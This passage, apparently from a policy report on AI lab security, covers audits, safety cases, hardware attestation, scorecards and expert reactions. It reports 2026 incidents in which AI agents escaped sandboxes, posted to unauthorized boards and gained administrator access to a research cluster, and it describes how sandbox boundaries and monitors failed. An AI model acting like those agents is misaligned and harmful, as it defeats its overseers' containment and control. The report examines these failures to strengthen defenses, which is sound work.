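| SB 53 | Practices for securing unreleased weights | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The company, which must keep the full text for five years |
| EU code | A summary, where necessary | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken protections | The AI Office |
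| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A Risk Report every three to six months | Material affecting legal duties, intellectual property, public safety or privacy | At least 200 employees, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company, plus outside reviewers in some cases |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, is one company's response to both sets of rules. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers models released to outsiders. It applies to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The models that reached outside systems that summer were internal, so this part matters more than its length suggests.

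New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law on published frameworks but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. If the states publish enough of these reports, outsiders could rely less on leaks and companies' own blog posts when comparing claims with incidents.

### Audits

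Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York made a general requirement. If auditors check only whether a lab followed its own framework, a vague framework will be easier to approve than a precise one. Auditors could instead check each item on a list like RAND's 262 controls for SL3.

Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and would support state laws until Congress acts. The White House chose a voluntary route, and on September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police," and no one can enforce it in court.

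Some labs already planned to use auditors. Anthropic's 2025 standard called for an independent check of its threat model, an audit of a sample of its controls, and regular test attacks by outside experts with a strong record in competitions. The company planned to share the findings with its management but did not commit to publishing them, so they gave outsiders little basis for judging the dispute over cloud partners.

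Sampling can also miss rare violations that matter for security. Suppose 2 percent of a lab's approvals for access to weights broke the rules. An auditor who checked 100 approvals at random would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1 in 1,000 broke the rules, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, and the auditor would need to check almost 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance. An audit therefore needs commissioned attacks as well, because a sample that reveals sloppy habits can easily miss the one exception that a thief could use.

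Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. They receive the report with almost no redactions so they can judge whether the public version omits anything important.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would stop an outside researcher from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust can decide that the second condition applies, and the trust can also request a review at any time. People connected to the company therefore mostly decide when a review happens.

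Anthropic also commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review can catch missed deadlines, such as the round of model tests that Anthropic said in 2024 it had finished three days late. The review can't show whether the security works, because the policy limits it to procedure.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator who works inside a lab for months could count the exceptions to a security rule, see how often approvers refuse requests, and watch what happens after an alarm. Labs have published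 almost none of this information. But the evaluators would need access to security records as well as models, and the pledges mainly concerned the pace and safety of AI development.

An evaluator also creates another way in. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report from the British security institute RUSI, drew on 39 experts to map these risks. The researchers identified seven, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. They also described three levels of access:

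- **Black-box:** the evaluator sends questions to the model and sees the answers, with only basic documentation.
- **Grey-box:** the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal signals or can retrain it on new data.
- **White-box:** the evaluator sees everything, including the weights and training data, together with documents on the lab's security architecture.

These levels suit someone testing a model better than someone auditing a lab's security. An auditor needs the architecture, settings and logs, but has no obvious need for the weights. Giving an auditor the documents without the model would reduce what a thief could gain by breaking into the auditor's systems. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access, which shows why limiting an auditor's access is worthwhile.

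Hurel and colleagues found no agreed definition of how much access is enough for outside evaluators. The EU code commits companies to giving them "sufficient access, information, time and resources," but leaves the companies and evaluators to argue about what that means. The researchers recommend common access levels, limits on how long access lasts, and a clear division of security duties between labs and evaluators.

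### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people. Safety cases have recently entered the debate about frontier AI. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed them for training runs, and Anthropic's requirement for a "strong argument" is a looser version of the same idea.

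A lab might claim that a criminal group can't copy its model weights without being caught, because the smallest useful copy takes 4.6 days to send at the lab's limit of 10 megabits per second and staff usually find intruders within two days. Its evidence would include proof that the limit covers every route out, a list of every copy of the weights, and the results of test intrusions. Outside readers could then look for flaws in each part. They might find that backups are exempt from the limit, that the list omits a forgotten copy on a research cluster, or that a real thief could hide better than the testers did.

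This is more useful than a list of controls because it shows how the controls are supposed to work together. It also shows which numbers to compare, in this case the speed of detection and the speed of copying, even if the lab gives those numbers only to an auditor.

As Mowshowitz pointed out, a company that grades its own argument can approve almost anything. In nuclear power and some other industries, a regulator can reject a company's case and keep a plant closed. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that developers will disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

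### Technical verification

Attestation, the signed hardware report used in confidential inference, works best for narrow questions, such as whether a server is running a particular program. It can't show how many people approved an engineer's access last week.

The cloud dispute illustrates what attestation could add. If Anthropic ran every copy of Claude inside a full trusted execution environment and released the keys only after attestation, a cloud company's administrators couldn't read the weights remotely. Anthropic could show this to its auditors, and perhaps to the public. But Habryka's scenario involved people standing next to the server with time and an executive's permission, and chip makers mostly exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models. Attestation would have narrowed the disagreement to whether a determined team could break the hardware, which outside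 researchers can at least test on machines they buy themselves.

### Scorecards

Several groups rate AI labs for people who won't read the policies closely. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies using public documents and a questionnaire they can choose to answer. AI Lab Watch has also scored labs mainly on what they have published. A lab therefore generally gets credit only for the security controls it has described, since the graders can't see the others.

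Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each of ten controls that a lab has publicly described:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in place | 6 | 9 |
| Controls described in public | 6 | 3 |
| Score | 6 | 3 |

Lab B is better protected than Lab A but gets half its score. Two more posts about controls Lab A already has would not change its score, but Lab B could triple its own in an afternoon without improving its security. The bias is smaller when labs' actual controls differ a lot, because a lab with hardly any controls has little it can truthfully describe.

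Companies can also lose points on scorecards for disclosing failures. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 revealed an eleven-month failure that nobody outside the company had found. A grader who deducts points for known failures would mark Anthropic down, but not a rival that had the same problem and hadn't disclosed it. OpenAI took a similar risk in 2026 when it explained what had gone wrong in its training environment.

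Graders could reduce both problems by recording "not disclosed" separately from "not in place." Lab B would then score between 3 and 10, which is harder to rank but closer to what the grader knows. Graders could also give more credit for controls that an auditor has tested than for those a company has only described, and count failures that labs report themselves less heavily than those that outsiders discover.

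## How security practitioners have responded

Scorecard graders mostly compare documents, while engineers who build and defend similar systems could judge whether a design would work. Few of these engineers have published signed assessments of the labs' designs. The published reactions to OpenAI's two posts of 2024 came mainly from technology news sites and commentators. More specialists commented in 2026, but most of them were reacting to that summer's breakouts, and some had a product to sell or an employer to defend. Their reasons matter more than their number, because there are far too few of them to represent the profession.

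### Signed chips and control of computing

The main objection on record from 2024 concerns a sentence in OpenAI's May post, which said that accelerators with their own cryptographic identity could make weights "decryptable only by GPUs belonging to authorized parties." Video Highlight's *OpenAI Wants to TRACK GPUs?!* summarizes a video in which AI commentator Matthew Berman called the plan highly concerning. He feared that only "authorized" parties would be able to train and run models, and that approval rules would shut out small companies. Geeky Gadgets' *OpenAI moves further away from open source AI* raised a milder worry, that tying models to particular hardware would centralize control and limit open-source AI.

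Berman's reading goes further than OpenAI's text. Under OpenAI's proposal, the owner of a model encrypts its weights for particular chips, so a thief who copies them can't run the model elsewhere. Anyone who owns one of those chips could still run an open model on it, because the chip doesn't check whether someone has approved the model. OpenAI didn't specify who authorizes the chips. The owner of the weights is the obvious candidate, though a cloud company or a government could also do it.

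Other people have proposed the kind of check that Berman feared. The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* suggests putting a safety check in CUDA, the closed-source Nvidia software that AI programs use to run on the company's chips. As a concession, the check could apply only to models at or above Anthropic's ASL-3 capability level. Nvidia's software would then control what many developers could run on their own hardware. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, commenting on chip regulation in general, would accept such controls only on machines too powerful to run at home, and only if the limit rose as ordinary computers improved. A check that needed permission over the internet would also fail in the air-gapped facilities that the draft SL5 standard calls for.

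Control could also become more concentrated without any such check. In *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, a newsletter writer covering a discussion among programmers on Hacker News warned that if regulators or large customers start to require attestation, compliant work will run only on certified chips and a few manufacturers will become permanent gatekeepers. This is the most plausible version of the objection, because an attestation report depends on the manufacturer's signing key and someone has to decide which manufacturers to trust.

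Competition among chip makers weakens the objection somewhat. VentureBeat described AMD's Helios system as an open-standards alternative to Nvidia's attested racks, but a market with two large suppliers still has few gatekeepers. Jang noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic trains and runs models on those chips as well as on Amazon's and Nvidia's. A strict attestation rule would therefore have excluded some of the hardware Anthropic uses, which gives labs a reason to oppose such a rule for now.

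OpenAI has kept arguing for controls in hardware. In September 2025 its head of hardware, Richard Ho, said that most safety work is in software and assumes the hardware will do the right thing, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He wanted kill switches built into AI clusters, along with sensors for abnormal behavior. Ho was worried about the models themselves, whereas OpenAI had mentioned remote kill switches in May 2024 as a way to isolate a data center or wipe its data after a break-in.

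Ho wasn't responding to the complaint about centralization, and a switch on a lab's own cluster doesn't restrict anyone else. The same switch in chips sold to other companies would be much harder to justify, since whoever controlled it could turn off a customer's machines.

### General posts that also recruit

Readers could fairly complain that both 2024 posts were general and helped OpenAI hire. The May post ends by inviting security researchers to get involved, including through a grant program. The June post addresses "other AI research labs and security professionals," who are also the people OpenAI wanted to recruit. No prominent practitioner seems to have made this complaint in detail under their own name, so the evidence for it has to come from the posts themselves.

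It fits the May post better, since the June post includes specific rules that another lab could copy. The wish to recruit may even have encouraged some of this detail, because a list of principles is unlikely to impress experienced engineers.

Trade journalists mostly repeated what the posts said. Maginative's *OpenAI Calls for Evolution in AI Infrastructure Security* (2024) summarized OpenAI's six measures approvingly and said they built on the work of labs such as Anthropic. The Decoder was more neutral and noted that there was still no foolproof protection against prompt injection, a risk the six measures don't address. Neither article quoted an outside security engineer.

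### The confidential inference paper

Journalists gave OpenAI's posts little coverage, and confidential computing specialists have given the 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic even less review. The developers of OpenPCC were the bluntest, dismissing it as a high-level overview. They had a reason to stress the difference because they were proposing their own design, but the description is accurate. Habryka used the paper as a standard to criticize Anthropic in the dispute over cloud partners.

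Engineers at Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, cite the paper for mutual attestation in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025). In mutual attestation, both the model's owner and the user check the protected machine before trusting it. Red Hat and the Tinfoil project were exploring a system that, like the paper's, releases the decryption key only after attestation. The system packages the encrypted weights as a container image, the standard format companies already use to distribute cloud software.

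The container format is a practical addition because it lets cloud teams handle a very large encrypted model with tools they already use. Red Hat planned to develop all of this openly on GitHub, where outsiders could run and criticize it, but warned that the work wasn't part of any supported product.

The paper's influence on this work looks modest. Red Hat wrote that Anthropic had "also defined" mutual attestation, which doesn't credit the company with the idea. It cited the paper alongside three other references: Microsoft's account of its own service, a study of Nvidia's hardware and Tinfoil's documentation. Red Hat's engineers could probably have built much the same system without the paper, though it gave them a lab's description of what model owners need.

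Forum writers were more interested in the general approach than in the paper's details. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argued that the approach would protect weights as well as prompts, and put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such a service by mid-2027 at about 70 percent. OpenAI's limited test in November 2026 made its own launch look more likely, but Anthropic had announced nothing comparable. Jang's point about hardware is one possible explanation for slow progress. Nvidia began work on confidential computing for its accelerators because a single customer asked for it, and support still varied widely between chip makers.

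### Basic precautions and the breakouts of 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, cybersecurity practitioners mostly blamed companies for skipping basic precautions, while the AI safety community mostly saw a failure of alignment, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The essay argues that known methods would have prevented the incident, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools and companies organized to adopt them.

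The disagreement affects how much to expect from OpenAI's redesign. Isolating workloads and removing shared services should fix most of the problem if the main cause was carelessness, but these measures will need constant updating if future models keep getting better at finding ways out. OpenAI has decided to repeat its simulated attacks before each frontier training run, which suggests that it expects at least some of this improvement.

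Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, blamed such breakouts on carelessness. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, he said the industry knew they could happen and hadn't taken the basic measures to prevent them. The interview also discusses a "grad student lab" security culture inside labs whose staff work long weeks to release products. Saxe has since co-founded a security company, so he may benefit if labs seek outside help, but his criticism also covers his former employer.

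Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, openly criticized OpenAI's response in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). By his account, one of the company's teams saw an agent posting to an unauthorized message board in late May but did nothing until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a server. The team then rebuilt the server without fixing a known flaw that was already weeks old, and by July 19 the agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

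If Green's account is right, OpenAI had a warning more than a month before it acted. OpenAI's August deadline for clearing serious alerts addresses that problem much more directly than a better sandbox, which would not have solved it. Green also pointed to similar incidents at Anthropic and Google.

In *AI safety vs security*, Alderson found the same weakness in the labs' own reports and wrote, "Detection is not containment." He quoted Anthropic's admission that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed training environments in use for longer. He also objected to calling a problem "largely solved" when an attack still succeeds 1 time in 500, which is especially worrying in training because a model makes so many attempts.

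Green published his post on September 30, more than three weeks before OpenAI explained its offline training environment, so his criticism applies to the systems and response that OpenAI was replacing. Very few named specialists have since assessed the October design.

### Physical separation

Security experts told the trade publication CRN that labs might need fully isolated environments to test the models with the strongest hacking abilities, because OpenAI's agents had already got past ordinary network restrictions (Alspach, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

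Steven Adler's doubts about moving research teams into the data centers are about training. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, now runs Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that works on AI safety benchmarks. In September he wrote that if a press report about Astra's design was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

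The OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously on X gave similar reasons why the work is difficult. The engineer wrote in September that people regularly asked why OpenAI couldn't simply unplug its models, and saw this as a sign of a growing gap between what the public expects and how labs train and test models. The engineer still considered the problem solvable. Readers can't verify an anonymous employee's account, and OpenAI benefits if the public thinks containment is hard. But the engineer's main reason, that researchers constantly change these systems, is consistent with the configuration mistake that month.

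These positions can be reconciled, because whether a lab should air-gap a system depends on the work the system is used for. A dangerous-capability test can use a fixed set of tasks and a small team, so a lab could run it in a sealed facility at a tolerable cost. Training involves many more people and tools. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure by July 2025. Neither side has published an estimate of what air-gapping would cost for any particular kind of work.

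Adler's doubts were about OpenAI separating its clusters while other labs did not. If only one lab pays for physical separation, it loses time to its competitors, and the models in their clusters can still get out. Requiring every lab to separate its clusters would remove much of that disadvantage, though researchers would still have to travel to the machines.

The term "air gap" also causes confusion, because some people use it for a cluster from which a model can't reach the internet, while others mean a network with no outside connection at all. OpenAI's October design is meant to provide only the first.

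### What practitioners look for

These commentators have no shared checklist, but their arguments and the earlier dispute over Anthropic's policy suggest six things to look for in a published design.

A published design should state a threat model. The chief executive of the software company Coder pointed out in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that RAND's five security levels don't rate how well a sandbox contains an agent.

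A published design should list its exclusions. Habryka and Anthropic's staff could argue precisely about cloud partners only because Anthropic had written down whom it left out. Security researchers gave a technical reason to care about scope in SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*. In seven cases they had presented at the Black Hat security conference, coding tools' sandboxes failed because trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with the restricted agent. They concluded that a boundary has to cover every system that receives or acts on an agent's output.

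Coder's chief executive favored a draft scheme from March 2026 for scoring sandboxes, which lets readers compare designs by number. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including its network boundary and its handling of credentials, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. A layer scores 1 if the agent can ignore it, and 2 if the agent can't bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it. Higher scores go to restrictions that nobody can reverse once they are in place, or that are part of the structure itself. On this scale, a barrier that depends on a correct DNS setting, like the one that failed in September 2026, would probably score no more than 2. Coder is a vendor and may benefit from a scoring scheme, but the distinction between settings and structure is still useful.

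Test results should show that the system stops attempted violations. The researchers in SC Media distinguished a policy that an agent is expected to follow from a control that prevents it from acting. They also wanted tests to cover the tools and software around the model, not just the model itself.

Updates matter because these systems change quickly and the first account of an incident can be incomplete. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, praised OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing incident reports they could have kept to themselves. But he said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the public couldn't fully verify the timeline or know whether the companies had left anything out.

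Finally, other people should be able to run some of it. Mickens understood why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but he noted that when more people examine a system, they find more of its problems.

| Document | Threat model | Exclusions | Numbers | Evidence of testing | Later updates | Can others run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Broad | Few | None | None | Later documents link to it | No |
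| OpenAI, June 2024 | Assets named, attackers not | None | Almost none | A break-in test, findings withheld | Changes appear in later posts | Only the open-source parts |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Staffing, but no bandwidth limit | Planned, no published results | Yes, but the policy later dropped its list of attackers | No |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Yes | None | None | None announced | No, though Red Hat is working on a similar system |
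| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes, including its own models | Few | Alert times and monitoring cost | Simulated attacks begun | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Yes, a model trying to get out | Some outside connections remain | Scale of the test | Yes, with weaknesses found | Yes, in November | No |

Anthropic's 2025 report is strongest on exclusions, and OpenAI's October 2026 post is strongest on testing. OpenAI ran the test itself, with its own models, so it is weaker evidence than an attack by an outside team. But OpenAI described the attackers' goals and disclosed what they found, which is far more than it offered about the unnamed consultancy's test in 2024.

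None of the six documents comes with a complete system that others can run. Cohere's encrypted service comes closer, but it doesn't cover a research cluster. A lab could partly address Mickens's point by releasing a working copy of its sandbox with the addresses, credentials and alarm thresholds removed. Outside specialists could then attack the copy, which would be more concrete to review than a blog post.
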